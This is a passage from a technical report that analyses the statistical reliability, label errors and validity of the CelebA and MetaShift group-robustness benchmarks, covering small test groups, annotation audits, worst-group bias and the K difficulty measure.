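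The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but the 180 photographs probably show far fewer than 180 men, since CelebA has about twenty photographs of each person. A network that misclassifies a man's hair in one photograph will probably do so in others. If the images showed 30 men, six times each, and errors on the same man had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would double and group DRO's standard error would rise from 2.3 to 3.3 points. The true numbers may differ, but the published standard errors are more likely too small than too large.

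### Sixty-five images in SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues give the size of the whole MetaShift test set, and their scores suggest that its smallest group probably has 65 images. They trained each method three times and reported the mean score with a ± value for the variation between runs. In several cases that value is 0.0, so all three runs must have had the same score. Those scores are 81.5%, 83.1% and 84.6%, which match 53, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 65. No other group size below 100 produces all three percentages.

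Most of the remaining scores are also consistent with a group of 65 images. The mean accuracy of three runs on 65 images must be a multiple of 1/195, and 15 of the 17 scores in the setting without attributes fit. The other two could come from runs in which a different group had the lowest accuracy. A size of 65 is also plausible because the group would have about 75 test images if its share of the test set matched its share of the training set.

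ERM scored 82.1% without attributes. With 65 images in the test group, the standard error of that score is 4.8 points. The best method in that setting scored 85.1%, which is six more correct answers than ERM over three runs, or two per run.

### Why repeated training runs miss this error

Yang and colleagues' ± value for ERM is 0.8 points, much smaller than 4.8, but it measures only the variation between random seeds. A new seed changes how the network learns, for example by changing the order of the training images, while the 65 test images stay the same. The ± value therefore does not measure how much the score would change with 65 other photographs, which is what the 4.8 estimates.

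To separate the two sources of error, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that a newly trained network classifies test image $i$ correctly. If the errors in each run are otherwise independent, the variance of a mean over $R$ runs is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\pi_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{E}[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)]}{nR}$$

The first term comes from the choice of test images and the second from training. More training runs reduce only the second. If every run gives the same answer on every image, each $\pi_i$ is 0 or 1, the second term is zero, and the first equals $p(1-p)/n$. A method that scores 83.1% with a reported variation of 0.0 could therefore still have a standard error of 4.6 points.

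The printed ± values make the scores look even more stable. Yang and colleagues call them standard deviations, but if three runs on 65 images give different scores, the standard deviation must be at least 0.7 points. Several MetaShift scores have a ± value of 0.4, which is 0.7 divided by $\sqrt{3}$, so the printed values appear to be standard errors of the three-run mean.

### Comparing methods on the same images

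Benchmarks normally test all methods on the same images, which allows a more sensitive comparison of two methods than treating their scores as separate samples. If the images happen to be unusually difficult, both scores fall, and much of this shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Images that both methods classify correctly, or both misclassify, tell us nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only method A gets right, and $c$ the number that only method B gets right. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

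$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the methods are equally accurate on the group, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. A sign test calculates the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed disagreements.

Group DRO's ten-image lead over upweighting on CelebA could come from several patterns of disagreement:

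| Only group DRO correct | Only upweighting correct | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 14 | 4 | 3% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |

The accuracies are the same in every row, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. A reader can't tell from the two scores alone which row applies, so papers should publish each method's prediction for every test image.

Some of the MetaShift comparisons are inconclusive even under the most favourable pattern of disagreements. In Liang and Zou's test with 12% minority images, CDANN scored 75.0% and ERM 71.5%, a difference of five images out of 144. If both scores came from the same group and the methods disagreed on only five images, all in CDANN's favour, a split this uneven would still occur by chance 6% of the time. For the two-image gap in a SubpopBench run, the corresponding figure is 50%.

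Testing two methods on the same images reduces the number of images needed to compare them, but 65 is still too few. Suppose the methods score about 84%, are three points apart and disagree on 10% of a group's images. For that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, the group would need about 420 images if both methods were tested on the same ones, and about 1,200 if they were tested on separate sets.

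The worst group may differ between methods. If ERM does worst on outdoor cats and another method does worst on indoor dogs, their worst-group scores come from entirely different images. Comparing the methods on each group separately avoids this problem and shows whether a gain on one group came with a loss on another.

### Why the minimum is too low on average

Even if each group's accuracy is an unbiased estimate, the lowest of several estimates is biased downward. The measured minimum can never exceed the measured accuracy of any group, so its average can't exceed any group's true accuracy:

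$$\text{E}\bigl[\min_g \widehat{\text{acc}}_g\bigr] \le \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

The bias is largest when the groups are equally difficult, because any of them can score lowest by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups, with 144 test images per group as in Liang and Zou's test. The standard error is 3.3 points, and the lowest of four independent normal estimates is on average 1.03 standard errors below their common mean. The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore about 76.6%, and the measured worst-group accuracy would be below 75% in about one test out of five.

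If one group's accuracy is much lower than the others', that group almost always has the lowest measured accuracy, and the downward bias in worst-group accuracy nearly disappears. This happens with ERM on CelebA, where accuracy on blond men is far below the rest. Group DRO brings the groups' accuracies closer together, which increases the bias. If its true accuracy were 90% on all four CelebA groups, the expected measured worst-group accuracy would be about 89%. The test therefore slightly understates the benefit of a method that evens out accuracy across groups.

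A researcher can avoid this bias by identifying the worst group on the validation set and reporting that group's accuracy on the test set, but the validation set has to identify the group reliably. In the shelf test, the validation set that *HSFM* describes has only 34 cats, so one image changes the accuracy on cats by 2.9 points. Sagawa and colleagues expected skewed validation sets to also make tuning by worst-group accuracy noisier.

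Yang and colleagues selected networks on the test set for their results with all attributes known. This biases the measured accuracy upward, because it favours settings that happen to suit those particular images. It may cancel some of the downward bias from taking the minimum across groups, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to be equal.

### What accuracy within groups leaves out

Even a perfectly measured worst-group accuracy does not capture precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, which users may care about. Worst-group accuracy measures how often the classifier recognises blond men as blond. Precision among men is how often a man it calls blond really is blond, which depends on the sizes of the groups.

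Suppose a classifier is right on exactly 90% of the test images in every CelebA group, and take the annotations as correct.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond people it calls blond | 162 | 2,232 |
| Non-blond people it calls blond | 754 | 977 |
| Precision of "blond" | 18% | 70% |

Non-blond men outnumber blond men by 42 to 1. If a classifier is 90% accurate on both groups, it wrongly labels over four times as many men blond as it correctly labels blond. Its accuracy on non-blond men would have to rise to about 97.8% before half of the men it labels blond were actually blond. Its worst-group accuracy would still be 90%, because its accuracy on the other groups would not change.

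Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with worst-class precision, the lowest precision of any class. On CelebA, the class with the lowest precision is "blond". Across the networks they trained, the two measures were negatively correlated on the datasets they show. Networks with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher calibration error. The table gives their CelebA results with all attributes known. MMD trains a network to have similar features in every group, and square-root reweighting is a milder form of ordinary reweighting.

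| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-class precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 24.4% | 90.1% | 3.6% |
| ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% |
| Square-root reweighting | 82.4% | 69.0% | 5.8% |
| Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 8.0% |
| DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 8.9% |

MMD has the lowest worst-group accuracy and the highest precision because it rarely classifies anyone as blond. Group DRO classifies people as blond on weaker evidence. Its calibration is probably worse because it gives extra weight to blond men, which trains the network for a population with a larger share of them than the test set has.

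The results don't establish that the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision is fundamental, as Yang and colleagues describe it. A network that separates the classes more clearly can improve both measures, and a poor one can do badly on both. On CelebA, LfF, which trains a second network to correct a biased first one, had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0% and a precision of 45.2%, both lower than ERM's. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal in size, precision varied little between methods, with 17 of the 19 between 88.3% and 91.1%. The strong trade-off on CelebA is due in large part to how few of the people in it are blond.

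Papers should therefore report precision and calibration alongside worst-group accuracy, particularly for tasks with a rare class. Yang and colleagues note that low precision would be alarming in medical diagnosis, for example. Precision also changes with the population. If a model is 90% accurate on both blond and non-blond men, its precision in identifying blond men is 18% on CelebA's test set, 50% where one man in ten is blond and 90% where half are. Readers can calculate precision for their own population if a paper reports the accuracy on all four groups, and can judge how reliable the result is if it also reports the number of test images in each.

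## Errors and ambiguities in the labels that define groups

A larger test set reduces sampling error but does not correct wrong labels. A CelebA image belongs to the group "blond men" because annotators marked it as both Blond_Hair and Male, and a MetaShift photograph counts as an outdoor cat because someone tagged it that way. Labeling mistakes matter most in the smallest groups, where a few wrong images can make up a large share of the group.

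### Audits of CelebA's annotations

Liu and colleagues published neither the instructions given to the labelling company nor an error rate, so later researchers have rechecked samples by hand. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimated from 100 random images that 15% of CelebA's images have a labelling mistake. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022), Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand estimated that at least a third do.

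Neither figure is an error rate for hair colour, because each image has forty annotations. If 1% of annotations were wrong, independently of one another, about a third of the images would contain at least one mistake.

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, examined the attributes one at a time. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random images. Wu and colleagues then searched CelebA for faces that appear twice, for example because two websites had edited the same photograph differently, and compared the published labels of the two copies. Finally, they estimated error rates for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, which included Male but not Blond_Hair. For each of these attributes, two people rechecked at least 500 images labelled as having it and at least 500 labelled as lacking it,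 and settled their disagreements by consensus.

| Check | Blond_Hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators disagree | 10.1% of 1,000 images | 2.3% of 1,000 images |
| CelebA's labels differ between copies of a face | 2.2% of 5,068 pairs | 0.2% of 5,068 pairs |
| "Yes" is wrong | no estimate | 4.2% of 500 images |
| "No" is wrong | no estimate | 0.2% of 563 images |

Conflicts between copies are more common for images labeled "blond". Of the 1,606 paired images with that label, 112 (7%) have a copy labeled "non-blond", whereas 1.3% of the paired non-blond images have a copy labeled "blond".

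Comparing copies of a photograph cannot reveal a mistake made on both, and the gender labels suggest that such mistakes occur. If 4.2% of the "yes" answers for Male were wrong and the mistakes were independent, about 190 pairs would conflict, but only 12 do. The company may have made the same mistake on both copies, or Wu and colleagues' annotators, who saw only cropped faces, may have misjudged some people whom the company had judged correctly from the full photograph.

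In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three people recheck 50 images labelled "yes" and 50 labelled "no" for each attribute. Across all forty attributes, 85% of the rechecked CelebA labels matched their judgement, and most of the mistakes were among the "yes" labels.

These samples are too small to measure the error rate among blond men, who make up 0.9% of CelebA. Wu and colleagues' 1,000 random images would contain about nine blond men, and Terhörst and colleagues' 50 blond images would contain about three. Neither paper rechecked blond men as a separate group.

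### Why errors collect among the blond men

Suppose annotators wrongly mark a small fraction $f$ of the non-blond men as blond. These images move from a very large group to a very small one, where they make up a share of about

$$w \approx f \cdot \frac{66{,}874}{1{,}387} \approx 48f.$$

The same error rate has much less effect on the women, because there are only about three non-blond women for every blond one.

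| Non-blond people wrongly marked blond | Wrong images among 1,387 "blond men" | Share of "blond men" | Share of "blond women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 134 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 334 | 24% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 669 | 48% | 3.1% |

Wu and colleagues' pairs leave $f$ very uncertain. For men and women together, it would be about 1.3% if every conflict came from a non-blond person labelled "blond", and zero if every conflict came from a blond person whom the annotators had missed. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows examples of missed blond people. Such errors shrink the blond groups but hardly affect accuracy on the non-blond ones. Even if annotators had missed a tenth of the blond men in the training set, the missed men would make up only 0.2% of the "non-blond men".

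The test set has the same weakness. If 18 of its 180 "blond men" are not blond, a model that judged hair colour perfectly would score 90% on that group. Mislabelling 0.24% of the non-blond men as blond would produce those 18 images. The best scores earlier in this report, 88.9% for group DRO and 90.4% for DFR, are close to 90%, so a further gain of a few points might not mean better recognition of blond hair.

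The 90% figure is not a strict ceiling either, because a network can learn the annotators' mistakes. Wu and colleagues showed this with another CelebA attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. About 21% of its "no" labels were wrong, compared with 1.6% of its "yes" labels. They corrected the labels, checking 60,858 images by hand and using classifiers to help with the rest. A ResNet-50 trained on the original labels scored 94.0% on the original test labels but only 85.2% on the corrected ones, because it had learned many of the annotators' mistakes and the original test labels counted these as correct. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on corrected labels scored 95.3%.

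Large differences between methods remain after allowing for wrong labels. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, ERM classified 86 of the 180 images labelled as blond men as blond, and group DRO classified 160. If 18 labels are wrong, ERM recognised at most 86 of the 162 real blond men (53%), and group DRO recognised at least 142 (88%). Upweighting classified 150 as blond, ten fewer than group DRO, and the wrong labels could account for that entire difference.

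Methods that give rare groups more weight also give more weight to the label errors in those groups. If $f$ is 0.2%, the 134 mislabelled images make up 0.08% of the images used in ordinary training, but 2.4% of those the network sees if it sees all four groups equally often. Group DRO may give them even more weight, because mislabelled images keep the group's loss high. JTT has a similar problem, because it gives extra weight to the images its first network misclassifies, which are likely to include mislabelled ones.

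Unlike errors in the hair labels, which make a good classifier look worse, errors in the gender labels can hide part of a classifier's bias. They change the group in which an image is counted, but not the correct answer about hair colour. A blond woman labelled "male" is counted among the blond men, and a biased classifier will probably classify her hair correctly. Suppose the classifier is right on 40% of blond men and 85% of blond women. If a tenth of the people labelled as blond men are women, its measured accuracy on that group rises to 44.5%.

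If 4.2% of the 68,261 training images labeled male actually show women, and these women are blond as often as other women, then about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men" are women. The much lower rate of conflict between copies would imply about 45. Women whom annotators mistake for men may be blond less often than other women, so 690 is probably too high. Rechecking the 180 test images labeled as blond men would be quick and would remove most of this uncertainty from the scores. Finding the blond men whom annotators missed would also require checking the 7,535 test images labeled as non-blond men.

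### Where blond ends

Some disagreements about hair colour have no correct resolution, because there is no sharp boundary between dark blond and light brown. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed even more often about brown hair (284 of 1,000 images) and black hair (232) than about blond hair.

Warm stage lights or a strong flash can make brown hair look blond, and shadow can do the opposite, so the same hair may deserve different labels in two photographs. The label is also ambiguous for dyed hair, because it could describe either the colour in the picture or the person's usual colour. A classifier can only judge the picture, but an annotator who knows a celebrity as a brunette might answer differently. Hair with highlights or dark roots could be labelled either blond or not blond.

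The Blond_Hair label must also be yes or no, even when a hat covers the hair. When Wu and colleagues corrected the mouth labels, they added a third option, "information not visible", and used it for 797 images.

Leaving out doubtful cases makes the labels much more reliable. To build their own dataset, Terhörst and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotations of CelebA and a smaller collection, applied them to 3.3 million other faces, and kept only the confident predictions. Their evaluators agreed with the resulting blond label on all 100 images they checked. A hair-colour test could also exclude borderline images, but it would then not measure how classifiers handle ambiguous hair, where gender influences the prediction most.

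The annotators may have been influenced by gender when they labelled hair colour. If they called light brown hair blond more readily on a woman than on a man, gender would help predict the label even for two people with identical hair. Part of the correlation between gender and blond hair would then come from the labelling, and a classifier that judged men and women by the same standard would be marked wrong on some images. Wu and colleagues' figures for blond hair combine men and women, so they don't show whether this happened.

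### Training with imprecise or missing groups

Group DRO can tolerate some imprecision in the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by replacing Male with Wearing Lipstick and adding Eyeglasses, Smiling, Double Chin and Oval Face. They trained all networks with a strong weight penalty and scored them on the original four groups.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Group DRO with the original four groups | 86.7% |
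| Group DRO with the 64 imprecise groups | 78.9% |
| ERM | 37.8% |

The imprecise groups preserved 84% of group DRO's advantage over ERM. Few men wear lipstick, so nearly all the blond men fall into the 16 groups of blond people without lipstick. Giving these groups more weight therefore gives the blond men more weight, even though the groups also include blond women. The extra attributes were also noisy. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about Oval Face on 466 of 1,000 images, which is close to the rate expected from random labels.

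This is encouraging for users who have only a rough substitute for the attribute that matters. But the experiment tested only one substitute, which has an unusually close link to gender. It also left the hair labels unchanged, so it does not show that group DRO tolerates wrong class labels.

Missing group labels are a different problem, which *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* studied by hiding most of them. On CelebA, 8,030 of the 162,770 training images kept their group label, including 62 blond men. The paper proposes Worst-off DRO, which assigns the other images to groups in the way that makes the worst group's loss as high as possible:

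$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}}\ \sum_j q_j\, \hat R_j(\theta; \hat g)$$

Here $\hat g$ is an assignment of images to groups, $\hat R_j(\theta; \hat g)$ is the average loss on group $j$ under that assignment, and $q_j$ is the group's weight, as in group DRO. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the assignments that keep every known label and give each group roughly its known share of the data. Without the condition on shares, the algorithm could put a few of the hardest images into a group of their own. An image can belong partly to several groups.

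If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$, the maximum over all assignments in $\mathcal{C}$ is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss, so reducing that maximum lowers the bound. The algorithm tends to put images with a high loss into small groups with a high weight, which is where blond men should be if the network is misclassifying them.

| Method | Group labels used in training | Accuracy on blond men | Average accuracy |
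|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All 162,770 | 80% | 94% |
| Worst-off DRO | 8,030, plus the groups' shares | 49% | 95% |
| ERM | None | 45% | 95% |
| Group DRO on the labelled images only | 8,030 | 40% | 95% |

Worst-off DRO recovered little of the performance lost to missing labels. It classified about seven more of the 180 test images correctly than ERM did, a difference within sampling error. Group DRO did worse than ERM when it used only the labelled images, probably because 62 blond men are too few to learn from. Although the two papers trained and selected their networks differently, their results suggest that a rough attribute label for every image can be more useful than an exact label for one image in twenty.

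The theory behind estimating the groups' shares from the labelled images also assumes that labels are missing at random. This assumption holds when a researcher hides the labels, but people who decline to state their gender may differ from those who state it. For privacy reasons, the paper does not guess each person's missing label.

### Missing and overlapping tags in MetaShift

CelebA labels every image yes or no for each attribute, but Visual Genome's annotators tagged only what they noticed, so a missing tag does not prove that the object is absent. For example, if every cat without an "outdoor" tag were treated as an indoor cat, a cat on a dock without that tag would be in the wrong group.

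The indoor/outdoor task avoids this mistake if it uses only images with one of the two tags. The shelf tests are more vulnerable to it. A photograph of a dog on a bed below a shelf belongs in the test set, but it can end up in the training set if nobody tagged the shelf. Removing test images from the training data does not help, because a photograph with an untagged shelf is not in the test set. The training data may therefore already include some shelves, which the test treats as a new context.

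Correct tags can still leave an image's context unclear. Some dogs beside shelves may also be lying on sofas, which appear with cats in the training data. If a network classifies such a dog as a cat, the sofa may have caused the error, even though the test is named only for the shelf.

Wrong tags would also change the strength of the correlation. In Liang and Zou's hardest indoor/outdoor version, about 17 of the 1,700 training images go against the correlation. If 1% of the other images were tagged with the wrong setting, about 17 more would go against it, doubling the number of counterexamples available to the network. In SubpopBench's version, mislabeled images would make up a smaller share of the smallest group than in CelebA, because the groups are closer in size. If the smallest group is outdoor cats, there are four indoor cats for each outdoor cat, compared with 48 non-blond men for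 each blond man in CelebA. But that group probably has only 65 test images, so each wrong label can change its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

*SwordBench* excluded MetaShift because of wrong labels, but Liang and Zou's MetaShift paper gives no label error rate to compare with Wu and colleagues' figures for CelebA.

MetaShift also inherits Visual Genome's selection of photographs and its annotators' habits. If most of the outdoor cats are in gardens, accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on cats in city streets. If annotators tended to record the setting only when it was obvious, the tagged images will show clearer indoor and outdoor scenes than the untagged ones, and the classifier will be able to use the setting more easily than it could in ordinary photographs.

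### The objection to CelebA's gender annotation

Some objections to CelebA would remain even with better labels. Its Male attribute records an annotator's judgement of a stranger's face and allows only two values. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the association between this attribute and hair colour reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They conclude that CelebA "should not be used for benchmarking", although it does well on their tests of validity.

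Wu and colleagues' audit does not resolve this objection, because its 4.2% error rate measures how often one set of observers disagreed with another. Neither set consulted the people in the photographs, so even perfectly consistent labels could be wrong about them.

Papers that use CelebA usually explain why the task is useful rather than reply to Bell and colleagues. *ExMap* uses it because it tests strongly correlated features in a real-world dataset, which Waterbirds, with its pasted backgrounds, cannot do. Sagawa and colleagues chose it because models can learn spurious associations between a label and demographic information such as gender or ethnicity. Researchers need some record of gender to check whether a classifier fails more often on men or on women. Continuing to use CelebA also keeps new results comparable with those published since 2019.

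Researchers have kept using CelebA's hair-colour task despite its label errors. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* acknowledges the errors but reports that its training method still improves on ERM. ERM's worst-group accuracy stayed below 60% in most of the settings tested, while the new method's exceeded 70% in all of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used the task in 2026, while warning that the labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

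These arguments answer the complaint about noisy labels reasonably well, at least where the differences between methods are large. They are weaker against Bell and colleagues' objection. Calling the attribute perceived gender would be more accurate, and it is reasonable to study how a classifier treats people who look male or female to others. But the annotation would still sort everyone into two categories, and a general test of whether a training method handles spurious correlations does not need pictures of people.

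## Whether the two benchmarks rank methods meaningfully

Even perfectly labelled test images would not guarantee a useful ranking of methods. If CelebA and MetaShift both measure how well a method handles spurious correlations, a method that does well on one should usually do well on the other. Bell and colleagues found that such benchmarks often rank methods differently. They proposed three conditions for a valid benchmark, and CelebA meets them far more clearly than MetaShift.

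### Disagreement between benchmarks

Bell and colleagues used the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for SubpopBench to calculate how strongly the methods' scores on one dataset correlate with their scores on another. They used Pearson's $r$, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

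That example is weaker than it looks. Among the 17 methods in Yang and colleagues' results without attributes, DFR scores highest on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%), and the correlation between the two datasets is $r$ = +0.39. Yang and colleagues also don't list NICO++ under spurious correlation. It divides 17,483 test images among up to 360 groups, at least one of which has no training images.

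The disagreement between CelebA and Waterbirds is better supported. In the same 17-method results, $r$ is 0.30, but it falls to 0.02 without DFR. Between CelebA and MetaShift, $r$ is 0.42, or 0.25 without LfF, the one low outlier on MetaShift. Between Waterbirds and MetaShift, it is −0.15. Seventeen methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely (the 95% interval around 0.42 runs from about −0.1 to 0.75), but the results give little reason to expect a ranking on one dataset to carry over to another.

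### Three conditions for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues' first condition, ERM failure, requires ordinary training (ERM) to do much worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no problem for the methods to fix. They measure the gap with the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across the groups. If three of four groups have the same accuracy and the fourth is lower, a standard deviation of 10 points puts the fourth a little over 20 points below the others.

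The second condition, discriminative power, is that different methods get different scores. It is measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across the 22 methods in the study. This standard deviation was closely related to how much ERM's accuracy varied between groups, and was higher on benchmarks where ERM's accuracy varied more.

Neither spread shows that a ranking is right, and there is no true ranking to compare it with, so Bell and colleagues compare the benchmarks with one another. Their third condition, convergent validity, is that benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank methods similarly, and that agreement should fall as the difference in difficulty grows. For each benchmark, they plot its $r$ with every other benchmark against the difference in difficulty and fit a straight line. They measure how steeply the line falls; a slope of 0.34, for example, means that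 $r$ drops by 0.34 for each additional unit of difference.

### Measuring difficulty with K

This comparison needs a scale of difficulty. The obvious candidate is the mutual information between label and attribute, calculated from each group's share of the data, $p_{ya}$, and the overall shares of its label and its attribute value, $p_y$ and $p_a$:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{\text{groups}} p_{ya}\,\bigl(\log p_{ya} - \log p_y - \log p_a\bigr)$$

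The mutual information between the label and the attribute is zero if the two are independent and grows with the strength of their association. But it depends only on the group counts, not on what a network can learn from the images. For example, if digits are coloured according to their label, a network that sees only shades of grey cannot use the colour, but the mutual information is the same as for a network that can. Bell and colleagues argue that difficulty also depends on how easily the network can learn the attribute and the label.

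Their alternative, K, compares two versions of the same network on the test group with the lowest accuracy. One is trained with ERM. The other is trained with a weight on each image that is inversely proportional to the size of its group:

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i,y_i}}$$

On CelebA, a blond man gets a weight of 117 and a non-blond woman a weight of 2.3. Relying on gender therefore raises the second network's loss much more during training.

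Let $p_M(y_i \mid x_i)$ be the probability that network $M$ gives to the correct label of image $i$. If the labels are independent given the images, the likelihood of all the labels in the worst group is the product of these probabilities. K is the log of the ratio between the two networks' likelihoods, and the log turns the products into sums:

$$K = \log\frac{\prod_{i} p_{RW}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\prod_{i} p_{ERM}(y_i\mid x_i)} = \sum_{i}\bigl[\log p_{RW}(y_i\mid x_i) - \log p_{ERM}(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr]$$

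The published values are almost certainly averages per image rather than sums. If 2.39 were a sum over the 180 blond men, reweighting would have raised the probability of the correct answer by only 1.3% per image. As an average, 2.39 means that reweighting raised the geometric mean of this probability about elevenfold. K is then ERM's cross-entropy loss on the worst group minus the reweighted network's.

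The earlier calculation with prior odds shows how such a value can arise. If the evidence from a man's hair favours blond by 10 to 1, an ideal classifier trained on CelebA's proportions gives a 17% probability of blond, compared with 91% if the groups were equal in size. The log of the ratio between these probabilities is 1.7. It approaches 3.9, the log of 48, when the hair gives little evidence of being blond, and 0 when the hair is unmistakably blond.

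The same calculation shows that K includes difficulty caused by class imbalance as well as by gender. A man's prior odds of being blond are 1 to 48, which combine a factor of 5.7 from the rarity of blond people with a factor of 8.4 from gender, and weighting by group removes both. On a log scale, class imbalance accounts for about 45% of the prior. Reducing CelebA's K by that share would still leave it at about 1.3.

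### Checks on altered datasets

Bell and colleagues tested K on altered datasets in which they knew how the difficulty should change. They varied the correlation between hair colour and gender in CelebA by subsampling, keeping the total number of images constant. For Waterbirds, they generated new versions with different correlations between bird and background. K rose with the correlation in both datasets.

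They also added noise to parts of the Waterbirds images. Noise in the background or a plain grey background made the shortcut less useful and lowered K, while noise on the bird had the opposite effect. Mutual information stayed the same because the group counts had not changed.

Two new datasets with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds provide a further check. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds of Waterbirds with urban and rural ones. Animals vs. Plants is a control task in which a classifier must tell animals from plants in photographs from Asia and Europe. A simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features could not guess the continent better than chance, so the continent offers no practical shortcut.

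The mutual information in this table follows from the training counts, which for MetaShift are partly estimates.

| Dataset | Mutual information | K |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| Citybirds | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| MetaShift, indoor/outdoor | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 2.39 |

CelebA has the lowest mutual information and the highest K. The control task has the same mutual information as Waterbirds but a much lower K, as it should.

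K is also fairly stable. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by group DRO gave nearly the same values ($r$ = 0.97), as did changing the learning rate and batch size ($r$ above 0.9). However, Bell and colleagues always changed these settings for both networks together, so they did not test what happens when one is tuned better than the other.

### MetaShift beside the control task

The table gives the results for six of the benchmarks. ImageNetBG tests whether classifiers of nine kinds of object rely on the background, and MultiNLI is the collection of sentence pairs. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

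| Benchmark | K | ERM's spread over groups | Spread over methods | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues reject ImageNetBG on all three conditions, and MultiNLI and the control task on convergent validity alone. They keep MetaShift without discussing it separately. They give no cut-offs, but their verdicts imply that the cut-off for the spread over methods must lie between ImageNetBG's 2.16 and MetaShift's 2.95, and the cut-off for the slope between 0.03 and 0.15.

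Their reasoning allows a benchmark with a low K to be valid, because K describes what a benchmark measures and the three conditions concern whether it does so consistently. On this view, MetaShift is a sound test of methods for data in which the spurious correlation does little harm. This view is coherent, but it implies that MetaShift is a poor test of whether a method can overcome a strong spurious correlation, and many papers use it for that purpose.

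Methods differ no more on MetaShift than on a control task with no usable shortcut, and MetaShift's K is slightly lower. ERM's accuracy varies more between MetaShift's groups, but its spread of 6.47 points in the control task shows that groups can differ considerably for reasons other than a shortcut, such as class imbalance. Bell and colleagues judge the two benchmarks differently because of the slope.

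MetaShift's slope is weak support for the benchmark. The benchmarks closest to it in difficulty are the control task, ImageNetBG and MultiNLI, and Bell and colleagues reject all three. The closest benchmarks that they don't reject are more than 0.6 units of K away. A positive slope also means that MetaShift tends to agree most with benchmarks on which spurious correlation hardly matters, so the slope cannot show that MetaShift measures robustness to strong spurious correlations. However, MetaShift's small test groups add noise that weakens its correlation with every other benchmark. This flattens the line, so the true slope could be steeper.

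The spread over methods can also depend heavily on a single method. Yang and colleagues' results without attributes give a similar spread for MetaShift, 2.9 points, but leaving out LfF reduces it to 1.6. On CelebA, leaving out LfF only reduces the spread from 7.7 to 7.5 points. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can inflate a standard deviation.

A more direct test of the ranking is for other researchers to repeat the experiment. With all attributes known, Yang and colleagues found DFR ahead of group DRO on CelebA, and group DRO ahead of resampling. Bell and colleagues found the same order, with DFR at 87.8%, group DRO at 87.2% and resampling at 85.4%. On MetaShift, Yang and colleagues found group DRO and resampling tied at 85.6%, but Bell and colleagues found resampling ahead, at 80.0% to 75.9%. Bell and colleagues' lower scores may be partly due to selection on the validation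 set instead of the test set, but an order that appears in only one study is a poor basis for choosing between these two methods.

CelebA's advantage over MetaShift is clearest when the differences between methods are large. It can separate methods that fail on the worst group from methods that do well, but it provides little evidence about which of the best methods is better. In Bell and colleagues' results, for example, DFR's lead over group DRO amounts to one more blond man classified correctly per run.

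### Limits of the three tests

Each slope summarises one benchmark's agreement with at most ten others, and the benchmarks are not independent. Citybirds copies Waterbirds apart from its backgrounds and has the same K, so the two should agree closely. That agreement makes both their lines steeper, and their slopes are the highest in the study. CelebA has no other benchmark with a similar K. The next one below it, the chest X-ray set CheXpert, has a K of 1.35, more than a full unit lower. CelebA's slope of 0.34 therefore shows that it agrees less with very different benchmarks, not that it agrees with a similar one.

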